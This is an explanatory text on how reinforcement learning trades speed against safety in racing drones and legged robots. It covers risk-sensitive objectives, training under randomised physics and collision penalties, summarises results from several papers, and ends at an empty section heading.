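In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues found that drones behaved more steadily after training against more varied opponents. They trained the drones to race in groups of four against a league of past versions and differently trained policies, much as DeepMind had trained AlphaStar. The drones then raced Marvin Schaepper, one of the three champions who had faced Swift. External cameras tracked the drones, as in Pasumarti's experiments.

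When each flew alone, Schaepper and the learned policy finished every time trial without a collision. In five one-on-one races, the policy finished every time, but Schaepper completed only 53% of the race distance on average before crashing. In four races against three learned drones, he completed 58% on average, and the drones completed 92%.

Schaepper was usually behind, and Geles and colleagues report that he tried increasingly aggressive manoeuvres to catch up. His best opening lap fell from 6.63 seconds in the time trials to 6.06 in the one-on-one races. His best time for a whole race alone was 17.1 seconds, and the policy's best against him was 16.3, so he would probably have lost by racing safely. If only winning mattered, he had little to lose by taking more risk, so doing so was not necessarily bad judgement.

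The learned drones avoided collisions with opponents and overtook when they had an opportunity, but they kept consistent safety margins whether they were ahead or behind. Geles and colleagues consider this consistency an advantage for robots that share space with people, because it makes the robots predictable. Kaufmann and colleagues, by contrast, admired human pilots for adjusting their risk to their position in the race.

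In 64,000 simulated races between four drones, Geles and colleagues found that policies trained alone, which could not observe opponents, took first place most often, even though they crashed in most of their races. The league-trained policies finished far more often and were only 0.03 seconds slower per lap on average. They acknowledge that the crash-prone policies might be the better choice if only first place counts. Designers can adjust this trade-off by changing a reward coefficient that concerns how close the drones fly to one another.

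### Counting only the worst outcomes

A controller can also become more cautious without any change to its reward if it ranks actions by something other than their average result. A common alternative is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst fraction α of outcomes. At α = 30%, for example, the controller compares actions by the average of their worst 30% of outcomes.

Suppose that flying fast earns 10 with 70% probability and otherwise 0, while flying slowly earns 6 with 98% probability and otherwise 0. Fast has the higher mean, 7 against 5.88. But the worst 30% of fast flights all earn 0. The worst 30% of slow flights consist of the 2% that earn 0 and another 28% that earn 6, so their mean is

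(0.02 × 0 + 0.28 × 6) / 0.30 = 5.6

The preferred speed depends on α:

| Share of outcomes counted | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| All | 7 | 5.88 |
| Worst 72% | 5.83 | 5.83 |
| Worst 30% | 0 | 5.6 |
| Worst 2% | 0 | 0 |

A controller that counts less than 72% of outcomes flies slowly. The last row (α = 2%) shows a drawback of extreme caution. The controller rates the two speeds equally, and it would never take off if it could earn a guaranteed reward of 1 by staying on the ground.

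In this example, a penalty of more than 4 for each failure would also make slow flight the better choice on average. But engineers can often change CVaR's α after training, whereas changing the penalty normally means training again. To change α this way, they need a controller that predicts the whole range of possible returns. Sophy's critic predicted this range, but Sony still trained the car to maximise the average return. *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2021) describes an early robot that learned many levels of caution at once, so that users could choose one when they ran it. The paper argues that such robots should be cautious because the people who use, insure and design them are risk-averse.

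### A small drone that adjusts its own caution

Liu, van Kampen and de Croon (2022), in *Adaptive Risk-Tendency*, used this approach to fly a 27.5-gram drone through obstacles it had not seen before. The drone had four laser sensors, each pointing in a different direction, so it could easily miss an obstacle between the beams. It received a reward of 50 for reaching the goal, −25 for a collision and a small penalty for each step. Unlike many driving rewards, this one also penalised the drone for coming within 20 cm of an obstacle, and the penalty grew as the drone got closer.

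During training, the researchers drew a new α for each run. In flight, the drone predicted a range of returns for its chosen action and measured how widely the lower half was spread. When this spread grew, a formula lowered α, and when it shrank, the formula raised it again, between limits of 10% and 100%. They compared this adaptive setting with fixed ones in 100 simulated environments with 12 obstacles each:

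| Share of outcomes counted | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 59% | 17% | 24% | 18.52 |
| Worst 25% | 67% | 25% | 8% | 13.23 |
| Worst 50% | 66% | 28% | 6% | 9.46 |
| All | 57% | 41% | 2% | 8.05 |
| Adaptive | 70% | 15% | 15% | 11.76 |

The most cautious fixed setting more than halved the collisions, but nearly a quarter of its flights ran out of time. The adaptive drone collided about as rarely and reached the goal more often. With only two obstacles, the results hardly differed between settings.

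The drone made 15 real flights at each of three settings. It crashed five times when it counted all outcomes, and never at the 10% or adaptive setting. It was also faster on average with the adaptive setting than at 10% in all three test layouts. With no crashes in 15 flights, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 18% (at 95% confidence), so the real flights do not show that either setting was safer than in simulation. The drone also got stuck in the corner of a U-shaped obstacle at every setting. It had probably encountered few such shapes in training.

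The drone learned to predict how badly a flight might go, but Liu and colleagues wrote the formula that turned this prediction into caution. They also set how quickly α changed. The survey *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026) presents their system as a remedy for ordinary training, which often produces controllers that are indifferent to risk and therefore dangerous for fragile drones. *DRL-ORA* (2023) uses the same drone task to test another method of adjusting α during operation.

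### When more caution causes more failures

Small values of α can also make a robot less safe. Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, simulated a boat crossing water with obstacles and currents it could not observe. In the easiest setting, the boat reached its goal in 93% of runs when its controller considered all outcomes, but in only 31% when it considered just the worst quarter. Most of the cautious controller's other runs were recorded as collisions, but this category included leaving the test area, so some of these boats may not have hit anything.

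Zhang and colleagues attribute the failures to the information CVaR discards. Their alternative keeps every outcome but gives bad ones somewhat more weight. For each action, the controller finds the lowest average that any permitted set of weights would produce, then takes the action with the highest such average. The designers decide how far the weights may differ from equal weights. They also varied the weights during training, so the boat was trained with different levels of risk aversion.

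In the hardest boat setting, this method reached the goal in 87% of runs and collided in 13%. The same trained boat reached the goal in 83% and collided in 18% when it weighted all outcomes equally, so much of its advantage over older methods came from the training. On a simulated version of Liu's drone task, the new method succeeded in 84% of flights, compared with 69% for the older adaptive drone, but it collided slightly more often, in 7% compared with 6%. The new method mainly reduced the number of flights that neither arrived nor crashed.

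### A walking robot that can refuse

In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) gave a four-legged robot, ANYmal, a risk setting that an operator could change while the robot walked. They too tried CVaR, but it performed worst of the versions they compared, possibly because it ignored part of the range of outcomes. Their preferred method gives every outcome some weight, and it can make the robot risk-seeking by favouring good outcomes.

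They had the real robot try to climb steps of 27 and 41 cm. The counts below are calculated from their percentages, which fit eight attempts per setting at 27 cm and seven at 41 cm, although their text gives seven and eight, respectively.

| Setting | 27 cm: refused, failed, climbed | 41 cm: refused, failed, climbed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 2, 4, 2 | 6, 1, 0 |
| Neutral | 1, 6, 1 | 0, 7, 0 |
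| Risk-seeking | 0, 3, 5 | 0, 7, 0 |

The risk-averse setting was most useful at the higher step, which the robot could not climb at any setting. With the risk-averse setting, the robot stood in front of that step and ignored the command in six of seven attempts. At the lower step, the risk-seeking robot succeeded most often and failed least often. Trying to climb hesitantly may have been worse than trying decisively or not at all, although eight attempts are too few to be sure.

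The setting made a clearer difference in a simulated obstacle course. The risk-averse robot descended steep stairs safely every time, while the risk-seeking one usually fell. But the risk-averse robot did not attempt to cross a 55 cm barrier that the risk-seeking one usually climbed. When the researchers tried to produce the same range of behaviour by changing the reward for following speed commands, the most cautious version learned to stop walking.

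### Choosing the setting by reward

*Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion via Risk-Averse Policy Learning* (2023) describes walking robots trained on CVaR to cope with sudden changes of terrain, pushes and uncertain loads. However, the best level of caution varies with the ground, and an operator may not know it in advance. In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) let a program choose the level.

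The researchers trained several policies for a Unitree Go2, a smaller four-legged robot. The cautious policies were trained to maximise average return while keeping the mean of their worst 5% or 25% of returns above a minimum. Training adjusted this minimum as the robot's returns changed. An ordinary policy was trained only to maximise average return. The researchers tested the policies on flat ground, a ramp and artificial grass that hid soft cones.

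| Policy | Success on flat ground | Success on the ramp | Success on grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | 100% | 55% | 85% |
| Worst 25% | 100% | 70% | 60% |
| Average only | 100% | 30% | 55% |

The most cautious policy was best at staying upright on the grass, but on the ramp it took short steps and failed to climb it about 30% of the time. The ordinary policy moved faster and lost its balance more often.

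The selection program tried each policy in short episodes and increasingly used whichever earned the most reward. Within about two minutes, it settled on the ordinary policy for flat ground and the 25% policy for the ramp, where the 25% policy was also the most successful. On the grass, it stopped using the 5% policy, which was the most likely to keep the robot on its feet, and used both of the others.

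The 5% policy earned less reward per second because it moved more cautiously. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge that their program uses the training reward, so it does not favour safer policies that earn less.

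## Why does training under uncertain physics make policies cautious?

A policy trained on many versions of the physics can become cautious if it cannot tell which one it faces, even when its designers reward only average performance. Engineers create this uncertainty on purpose because no simulator matches a real machine exactly, and a policy trained on a single simulation may fail on a machine that differs slightly. Motors wear, batteries lose voltage, and friction changes from one floor to the next.

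The usual remedy is domain randomisation. At the start of each simulated run, the training program draws new values for quantities such as mass, friction and motor strength. If μ stands for one set of values and G(μ) for the policy's expected return under them, training maximises the average over all the draws:

E_μ[G(μ)]

The policy does not receive μ. A drone with strong motors and one with weak motors may look identical to it until they respond differently, so the policy has to choose one action that suits both.

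### Stopping within five metres

In an invented example, a robot drives towards a wall and starts to brake 5 metres away. It earns a reward equal to its speed if it stops in time, and nothing if it hits the wall. From a speed v, a robot that brakes at a metres per second squared (m/s²) needs v²/2a metres to stop, so it avoids the wall if

v ≤ √(10a)

With braking of exactly 5 m/s², the best speed is 7.07 m/s.

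Now suppose the braking varies from run to run, with every value between 3 and 7 equally likely, and the policy cannot observe it. At 7.07 m/s the robot would hit the wall in half of its runs and earn 3.54 on average. At 5.48 m/s it always stops in time, even with the weakest braking, and earns 5.48. At any higher speed, it loses more reward in crashes than it gains by going faster, so 5.48 m/s is best even without a crash penalty. In a typical run, with braking of 5, the robot now stops 2 metres before the wall.

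If the robot could sense how strong its brakes were before it chose a speed, it would drive at 5.48 m/s with the weakest brakes and 8.37 m/s with the strongest. It would average about 7.02 m/s and still never crash. Nearly all of the lost speed therefore comes from not knowing how strong the brakes are.

| Braking (m/s²) | Can the policy sense it? | Best speed | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | Not needed | 7.07 m/s | 0% |
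| Between 3 and 7 | No | 5.48 m/s | 0% |
| Between 3 and 7 | Yes | 7.02 m/s on average | 0% |
| Between 1 and 9 | No | 5.48 m/s | 25% |
| 3 in 2% of runs, otherwise 5 | No | 7.07 m/s | 2% |

The last two rows show that this caution can disappear. When braking can be anywhere between 1 and 9, the robot would have to slow to 3.16 m/s to be safe in every run. It gets more reward by driving at 5.48 m/s and crashing in a quarter of the runs. A penalty of about 9.5 per crash would be enough to make 3.16 m/s the best speed.

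When the brakes are weak in only 2% of runs, the robot gets the highest average reward by ignoring that possibility. Driving at 7.07 m/s averages 6.93, compared with 5.48 at the safe speed. The faster speed remains better until the crash penalty exceeds about 73, over ten times the reward for a successful run.

*RAPTOR* (Eschmann, Albani and Loianno, 2025) describes the same effect in drones. Some situations are critical only for drones with weak motors. A policy that cannot adapt has to take the action that saves those drones, even when it is flying one agile enough not to need it.

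### What randomisation cost a racing drone

Ferede, Blaha and colleagues at TU Delft, two of whom also helped develop MonoRace, measured this effect directly in *One Net to Rule Them All* (2025). Unlike MonoRace's networks, the policies they compared for each drone differed only in how much the simulated physics varied.

The researchers estimated the physical parameters of two real racing drones, a 3-inch and a 5-inch model. For each drone they trained four policies, one with the estimates unchanged and the others with every parameter varied by up to 10%, 20% and 30% respectively, in either direction. The drones flew a figure-of-eight course with seven gates. As with Swift, the policies were rewarded mainly for progress towards the centre of the next gate, and a collision ended the run. Each policy then flew 1,000 simulated runs and three real ones, each lasting up to 12 seconds.

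| Variation | 5-inch, simulated: gates, crashes | 5-inch, real: gates | 3-inch, simulated: gates, crashes | 3-inch, real: gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 59, 2.0% | 8–13 | 46, 0.6% | 5–7 |
| 10% | 55, 1.5% | 46–47 | 46, 0.3% | 38–39 |
| 20% | 58, 0.3% | 48–49 | 43, 0.0% | 35–36 |
| 30% | 49, 0.1% | 41–42 | 41, 0.0% | 37 |

On the simulated 5-inch drone, raising the variation from 0% to 30% cut crashes from 2.0% to 0.1% of runs and reduced the gates passed per run from 59 to 49. The 20% policy already had few crashes and passed only one gate fewer than the unrandomised policy. Going from 20% to 30% prevented two more crashes per thousand runs, but the drone passed nine fewer gates per run. The researchers appear to have trained one policy at each level, so some of this unevenness may be chance.

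The unrandomised policies looked best in simulation but failed on both real drones. Flying that fast was a reasonable risk only under the exact physics they had trained on. On the real 3-inch drone, the policy trained with 10% randomisation was fastest, averaging about 7.1 m/s, compared with 6.4 m/s for the 30% policy. The 10% policy was also fastest on average on the 5-inch drone, though the 20% policy passed slightly more gates. Three flights per policy are far too few to compare crash rates, though they are enough to compare speeds.

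Ferede and colleagues also trained a general policy on ranges wide enough to include both the 5-inch and the 3-inch drone. On the 5-inch drone, it passed more gates than the 30% policy in simulation and in reality, but it crashed more often in simulation, in 1.2% of runs. On the simulated 3-inch drone, which has about half the thrust-to-weight ratio of the 5-inch one, it crashed in 5.4% of runs. This result resembles the one for the robot whose braking varied between 1 and 9, since training to maximise an average may produce a policy that trades crashes on some weak machines for faster flight on the strong ones. The researchers did not test that explanation, and a single policy for such different drones may just be harder to learn.

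The reward probably slowed the drones too, because it drew them towards the gate centres whatever the physics. The researchers calculated that the fastest possible lap for the 5-inch drone, ignoring drag, would take 1.07 seconds. Their fastest policies took 1.6 seconds in simulation and 1.9 in reality. When they required the calculated path to pass through the centre of every gate, its lap time rose to 1.53 seconds, so the reward probably accounts for most of the gap in simulation.

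### From average physics to the worst case

Domain randomisation became popular as a way to make policies work on real robots at all. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a target. They varied 95 quantities, including the mass of each part of the arm, which ranged from a quarter to four times its normal value.

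On the real arm, a policy trained without this variation failed in all 10 attempts. A randomised policy with no memory succeeded in 67% of 12 attempts, and one with memory in 89% of 28. Memory let the second policy infer the physics from how the arm and puck had responded so far, much like the robot that could sense its brakes. The numbers of attempts are small, but the policy with memory also did better in simulation, with a success rate of 91% compared with 83% for the one without.

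Averaging over the physics can still hide poor results under some conditions. *EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) was an earlier attempt to correct this. In each training step, it simulated 240 robots with different physics. For the first half of training, it used all the runs to improve the policy, because concentrating on the worst ones from the start made learning unstable. After that, it ranked the runs by return and used only the worst 10%, which applies conditional value at risk to the physics.

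The researchers tested the policies on a simulated one-legged robot that earned reward for hopping forward and staying upright:

| Training | Average return | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed set of physics | 1,710 | 414 | 3,272 |
| All runs with varied physics | 3,224 | 1,354 | 3,604 |
| Worst 10% of those runs | 3,063 | 2,848 | 3,396 |
| Worst 5% of those runs | 2,889 | 2,633 | 3,083 |

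Training on the worst 10% of runs more than doubled the 10th percentile of return and lowered the average by only 5%. A return of 2,500 roughly corresponds to hopping for the whole run without falling. By that standard, the policy trained on all runs fell in more than a quarter of the test conditions, compared with fewer than a tenth for the policy trained on the worst 10%. Training on the worst 5% made both the average and the 10th percentile worse.

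Rajeswaran and colleagues report no significant loss from a more conservative strategy. That is fair for the average, although the best results dropped by about 6%. A hopping robot that falls loses all its later reward, so in this task the reward gained by avoiding falls largely makes up for the reward lost to caution.

The share of outcomes that designers train a policy on can determine whether a rare hazard affects its behavior. In the stopping example with weak brakes in 2% of runs, a policy trained on the worst 10% of outcomes would still drive at 7.07 m/s, while one trained on the worst 5% would slow to 5.48 m/s.

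*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) treats an error in the simulated mass or friction as an extra force on the robot. It trains a second policy, the adversary, to push the robot in whatever way reduces the robot's reward most. The adversary's reward is the negative of the robot's, and training alternates between the two policies.

Robots trained this way coped better with unfamiliar mass and friction than robots given ordinary training. They also did well when nothing disturbed them. The best two-legged walker scored 5,854, compared with 5,418 for ordinary training, and a simulated running robot's score rose from 5,093 to 5,444. On two other tasks, the score fell by about 1%.

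Robustness may still reduce speed, even though these results seem to contradict that. A policy trained for robustness can score higher because it learned a better gait, even if that gait includes a wider safety margin. The experiments compared trained policies with each other, so they don't show how close either kind came to the fastest possible gait.

The adversary's strength determines how much the policy prepares for bad conditions. An adversary that is far too strong can stop the robot from doing its task, and Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the adversary learns faster than the policy.

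Taken to the extreme, this approach replaces the average with the worst case, so that training maximises

min_μ G(μ)

*Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls this objective overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an opponent. In the stopping example, a worst-case policy would drive at 5.48 m/s even if the brakes were weak in only one run in a million. Optimizing for the average and optimizing for the worst case give the same speed when braking is equally likely to take any value between 3 and 7, but different speeds when the worst conditions are rare or very bad.

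### Recovering the lost speed

Engineers can make a policy less cautious by reducing the uncertainty before training. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that a policy trained on widely varying physics may behave conservatively even on the robot it was designed for. It recommends measuring the robot's most important properties first, then varying only what remains uncertain. If engineers knew that the example robot's braking was between 4.5 and 5.5, its best speed would rise from 5.48 to 6.71 m/s.

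Recorded data can also set the range of simulated physics. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) analyses methods that fit the distribution of simulated physics to data from the real machine before training begins. Rajeswaran and colleagues had earlier tried alternating between fitting and training. Their program started with a poor guess about the robot's mass and friction, ran the policy on a simulated target robot, updated the guess and trained again. It found a good policy after 11 runs on the target robot.

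A range can also be too narrow, which for one humanoid robot did more harm than a range that was too wide. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), the error in the robot's forward speed was 0.20 m/s with a moderate range, 0.27 with a wide one and 0.35 with a narrow one. The paper attributes the harm from very wide ranges to conservative behaviour.

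Another solution is to train a policy that adapts to the physics while it runs. Eschmann and colleagues trained 1,000 policies, each on a different simulated drone, so none had to be cautious enough to suit a weaker drone. They then trained one small network with a memory to imitate them all. This network has only 2,084 adjustable numbers, but it controlled 10 real drones weighing between 32 grams and 2.4 kilograms. The researchers report that it adapts to an unfamiliar drone within milliseconds.

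Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MAVEN*, applied the idea to fast flight between waypoints. A separate network estimates the drone's physics from its recent flight data and passes the estimate to the policy. They report high-speed flights with the drone's mass changed by up to 66.7%, and with one rotor losing up to 70% of its thrust. For their competitive racing drones, Pasumarti and colleagues also combined randomised training with rapid adaptation in flight, which they preferred to measuring each drone extensively. *Learning on the Fly* (2025) describes a system that keeps learning during flight and updates its model of the simulator's errors every three seconds.

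Extra information does not always help in practice. Ferede and colleagues gave their general policy its recent actions, its recent states or even the drone's true physical parameters, and none of these clearly improved its reward. They had expected an improvement and suggest that longer training or different settings might produce one. The stopping example shows how the best possible policy could use the information, but training may not find that policy.

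Adaptation also removes a margin that could protect the robot from sudden changes. Suppose the robot has correctly sensed braking of 7 and is driving at 8.37 m/s. If its brakes then weaken at all, it will hit the wall. The policy that could not sense its brakes would be driving at 5.48 m/s and would still stop in time if the braking fell from 7 to 3. An adaptive drone faces a similar problem if a rotor fails during a fast turn, because it needs flight data from after the failure before it can respond correctly.

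### Which hazards this caution covers

Training under uncertain physics protects against a hazard if the engineers varied it, if it occurred often enough to affect the average, and if it reduced the reward. Peng and colleagues tested the effect of variation by holding one quantity fixed at a time during training and then trying each policy on the real arm:

| Training | Success on the real arm | Attempts |
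|---|---|---|
| Everything varied | 89% | 28 |
| Mass of the arm's parts fixed | 64% | 22 |
| Friction of the puck fixed | 48% | 27 |
| Time between actions fixed | 29% | 17 |
| No sensor noise | 25% | 12 |

Leaving out variation in delays or sensor noise did more damage than leaving out variation in mass. An engineer who thinks of uncertain physics mainly as uncertain weight and friction could omit the variations that matter most.

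Varying the physics in training also gives some protection against changes in quantities that the engineers kept constant. When Rajeswaran and colleagues kept the hopping robot's mass constant but varied its friction and joints, the policy still handled a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when the mass had varied too. When Peng and colleagues stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, their policy with memory succeeded as often as before. But Ferede's policies for the 5-inch drone crashed in every simulated flight on the 3-inch drone, even after training with 30% variation, because the two drones' parameters did not overlap.

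The varied flight physics also left out vibration, which overloaded the accelerometers on Ferede's real drones at high speed, as happened with MonoRace's M17. The team solved the problem by mounting the flight controller on damping gel pads.

A hazard can also appear in training too rarely to affect the policy much. If engineers vary four quantities independently, the chance that all four fall in their worst tenth is one in 10,000. Few training runs will have this combination, and they will barely affect the policy's average return. A real machine may have this combination more often, because an old drone can have worn motors, a weak battery and damaged propellers at the same time.

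Finally, training under varied physics gives a policy no reason to avoid harm that its reward leaves out. Peng's robot arm was penalized 1 point at every step until the puck was close to the target, but it was not penalized for rough handling. It learned, among other tricks, to press on one side of the puck and tip it up before sliding it into place. This was harmless for a puck but might not be for a fragile object, and varying the friction would not have discouraged it.

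In *Quadrotor Navigation using Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information*, Lee, Rathod and colleagues (2025) dealt with uncertain physics and nearby obstacles separately. To prepare their drone for errors in its estimated mass, thrust and battery voltage, they varied the strength of gravity in simulation, which taught the policy to correct its thrust. To keep the drone away from obstacles, they penalised both being close to them and flying towards the nearest one. The drone completed 20 outdoor flights, covering 589 metres at up to 4 m/s, without a collision.

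## How do fast legged robots trade speed against falls and damage?

A running robot hits the ground with every step, so it can strain a motor or break a leg without falling. Ending a training episode after a crash discouraged racing drones from hitting gates, but it discourages only some of the damage a legged robot can suffer. Developers of legged robots also penalize hard landings, motor overload and jerky movements, or train the policy under explicit limits on them.

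### Who chooses the speed?

A legged robot's policy typically outputs target joint angles about 50 times a second, and a conventional controller turns these into motor torques. Some designers reward the policy for following a commanded speed, and others reward it for reaching a location within a time limit.

Margolis, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning*, trained MIT's Mini Cheetah, a four-legged robot weighing 9 kg, to follow speed commands from a human operator. The main reward was proportional to

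exp(−|v − v_cmd|² / σ)

where v is the robot's velocity, v_cmd is the commanded velocity and σ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. If σ is 0.25, for illustration, a robot that runs 0.5 m/s too fast or too slowly earns 37% of the full reward. The policy has no reason to run faster than commanded, so the operator decides how much speed is worth the risk.

Training with speed commands of up to 4 m/s from the start failed, and the robot jittered in place, because random movements almost never produced a fast run. Training worked better when it started with commands of up to 1 m/s and added slightly faster ones whenever the robot followed the existing ones well.

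In *ANYmal Parkour*, Hoeller, Rudin and colleagues (2023) gave the 55 kg robot ANYmal a goal and a time limit. They rewarded its position only during the last second, so the policy could slow down for difficult obstacles as long as it arrived in time. They still influenced its speed through the time limit and a penalty for moving slower than 0.2 m/s.

Researchers trained five skills, including jumping and climbing, and a navigation policy that chose between them. When the goal required climbing down from a box, the policy took the direct route if the box was up to about a metre high, but increasingly chose a longer, safer route from higher boxes. It chose the detour more readily when climbing up, which the researchers attribute to the disturbances they had added in training. The policy learned this caution without being told at what heights to change route, although the designers had made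 falls and hard impacts end the run.

### What the penalties prevent

ANYmal's basic reward for its movement skills included these penalties, some of which the researchers adjusted for particular skills:

| Behaviour | Amount subtracted at each step |
|---|---|
| Using motor torque | A small amount proportional to the torque squared |
| Exceeding a motor's torque limit | 0.2 for each newton metre (Nm) above the limit |
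| Exceeding a joint's speed limit | 1 for each radian per second above the limit |
| Changing the target joint angles abruptly | 0.01 times the squared change |
| Putting more than 700 newtons (N) on a foot | An amount proportional to the square of the excess |
| Hitting something with a knee or shank | 1 |
| Hitting something with the body, or putting more than 1,500 N on a foot | 200 |

A force of 700 N is about 1.3 times the robot's weight. The formula gives a penalty of 0.9 for landing on one foot with 1,000 N and 4.9 for 1,400 N. Above 1,500 N, the penalty jumps to 200.

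Hoeller and colleagues had to end training runs after very hard landings so that the robot would learn to climb down from a box safely. Without this rule, the policy learned to jump straight off, which worked in simulation but could have damaged the real robot. With it, the robot knelt at the edge, lowered its body and landed on its front legs while its back knees still held some of its weight.

Other penalties address problems that appear at speed. Margolis and colleagues noticed that the Mini Cheetah sank towards the ground and leaned forward when it ran fast, so they penalised both. He, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Agile But Safe*, penalised another four-legged robot, the 12 kg Unitree Go1, for having all four feet off the ground, because it cannot control its body properly in the air. They also trained it on uneven ground to prevent unstable gaits that exploited the simulator.

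Running fast does not always require straining the motors. He et al. compared their policy, rewarded for reaching a goal, with a version of Margolis's speed-following policy on the same model of robot. Both reached about 4 m/s in simulation, but peak torque was 23.5 Nm for the goal-reaching policy and 35.5 Nm for the speed-following one. On the real robot, the goal-reaching policy was faster, at 3.1 m/s compared with 2.5 m/s. He et al. had removed the part of Margolis's system that infers the physics from recent movements, so the comparison does not test the original Mini Cheetah system.

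### Speeds, successes and falls

The Mini Cheetah sustained 3.9 m/s indoors, a record for that robot, and averaged 3.4 m/s over 10 metres of grass. The operator had commanded 6 m/s indoors, and the simulated robot had reached about 5.5 m/s. An older and larger MIT robot, Cheetah 2, had already run at 6.4 m/s without reinforcement learning.

Margolis and colleagues describe one case in which the robot tripped at high speed, flipped upside down and landed on its feet. They give no fall rate because they considered it unsafe and impractical to record many such accidents on a real robot. In simulation, they found that training on rougher terrain reduced the range of speeds and turns the robot could follow on flat ground. The robot had no camera, so it could not adjust its gait to how rough the ground looked.

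ANYmal moved at up to 2 m/s and often used its motors' full torque. On each of three simulated obstacle courses, it reached the goal in 96% to 98% of 1,000 runs. Hoeller and colleagues show the real robot falling off a box, standing up and finishing, but they do not report how often it fell.

*High-speed control and navigation for quadrupedal robots on complex and discrete terrain* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster system from the Korean university KAIST. Their 27 kg robot, Raibo, ran over stepping stones at 4 m/s, jumped a 1.3-metre gap and crossed a wider one by running along two vertical walls. On the first wall, its front knees used the full 60 Nm that their motors could produce, so they had no torque in reserve.

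Raibo's controller separates choosing where to step from the movement itself. A planner proposes footholds, rejects those outside the range the policy trained on, and tests the remaining plans in a fast simulation before choosing one. The learned policy then tries to hit the chosen footholds. During its training, a second network generated harder layouts as the policy improved.

The real Raibo robot succeeded in all five attempts at each of three tests: with worn, slippery feet, with a box that tilted as the robot jumped, and with a stone 15 cm higher than its map indicated. Five successes in five attempts are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 45%. Raibo relied on external cameras and a map made in advance, because its estimate of its own position drifted too much at high speed and its onboard cameras could not see many of the footholds.

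*Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026) is about using more accurate motor models to make robots run faster. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2026) is about robots that combine several skills on difficult outdoor terrain.

### How Agile But Safe decides when to slow down

He and colleagues gave the Go1 one policy for running fast and another for getting out of dangerous situations. A separate network determines which one controls the robot. They trained all three in simulation.

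The agile policy controls a robot as it runs towards a goal among obstacles. The policy earns more reward when the robot runs faster in roughly the right direction, and loses 100 points of reward if the robot's body or legs hit something. A depth camera provides the distances to obstacles along 11 lines in front of the robot.

The deciding network predicts whether the agile policy will reach the goal without a collision. The researchers collected 200,000 simulated runs of that policy and trained the network to estimate a value V, which in its simplest form is

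V(s) = max{ζ(s), min{ℓ(s), V(s′)}}

Here s is the robot's current situation and s′ is the next one. The term ζ is 1 during a collision and −1 otherwise, and ℓ is negative when the robot is within half a metre of the goal. V is therefore positive in a collision and negative when the robot reaches the goal safely. In any other situation, V has the same sign as in the next one, so the situations leading up to the end of a run get the same sign as its outcome.

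A collision changes ζ abruptly, which made V hard to learn. The researchers therefore raised ζ gradually over the last ten steps before each simulated collision. Without this change, the complete system collided in 14.7% of test runs instead of 5.7%.

The agile policy stays in control as long as V is below −0.05. The margin below zero allows for errors in the network's estimate. When V reaches −0.05, a program searches for the combination of forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate that brings the robot closest to the goal over the next 0.05 seconds while keeping V below the threshold.

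The recovery policy then tries to reach those speeds as quickly as possible. It was trained from starting speeds of up to 5.5 m/s, and the researchers let the robot put its knees on the ground to brake harder. Once V is low enough again, the agile policy takes over.

The prediction concerns only what the agile policy would do, so the recovery policy may still prevent a collision when V is high. This arrangement works like a safety filter, but it relies on a learned estimate and cannot guarantee that the robot will avoid a collision.

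### What the recovery policy changed

The researchers tested the robot in simulation with eight obstacles packed into a smaller area than in training. They also halved and doubled the reward for speed. For each setting, they trained three policies and tested them in 10,000 runs. The speeds below include only successful runs.

| Reward for speed | Recovery policy | Reached the goal | Collided | Ran out of time | Average speed |
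|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | No | 83.2% | 15.5% | 1.3% | 2.04 m/s |
| Half | Yes | 85.8% | 2.9% | 11.3% | 1.87 m/s |
| Normal | No | 77.3% | 21.7% | 1.0% | 2.39 m/s |
| Normal | Yes | 79.1% | 5.7% | 15.2% | 2.08 m/s |
| Double | No | 73.3% | 26.1% | 0.6% | 2.55 m/s |
| Double | Yes | 78.9% | 4.4% | 16.7% | 2.15 m/s |

Without the recovery policy, a larger reward for speed made the robot faster and raised its collision rate from 15.5% to 26.1%. The collision penalty was the same in all three settings, so the larger speed reward made the policy's behavior riskier.

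With the normal reward, adding the recovery policy cut collisions from 21.7% to 5.7% of runs but raised timeouts from 1.0% to 15.2%, so the success rate hardly changed. In effect, the robot got stuck in most of the situations where it would otherwise have crashed. Getting stuck is usually better than crashing for a robot that might break or hurt someone, but the difference would matter less in a race where only finishing counts.

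The recovery policy also worked better than rewarding speed less. With the double reward for speed and the recovery policy, the robot averaged 2.15 m/s and collided in 4.4% of runs. With half the reward and no recovery policy, it was slightly slower and collided more than three times as often. The fast policy could keep running in open space because the recovery policy took over in tight spots.

In real-world tests, the complete system succeeded in at least nine of ten runs at each of two indoor sites and one outdoor site, with a top speed of 3.1 m/s. Its only collision in a dim corridor happened because the network that interprets the camera images failed to detect an object, and neither policy can avoid an undetected obstacle.

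### Penalties and constraints

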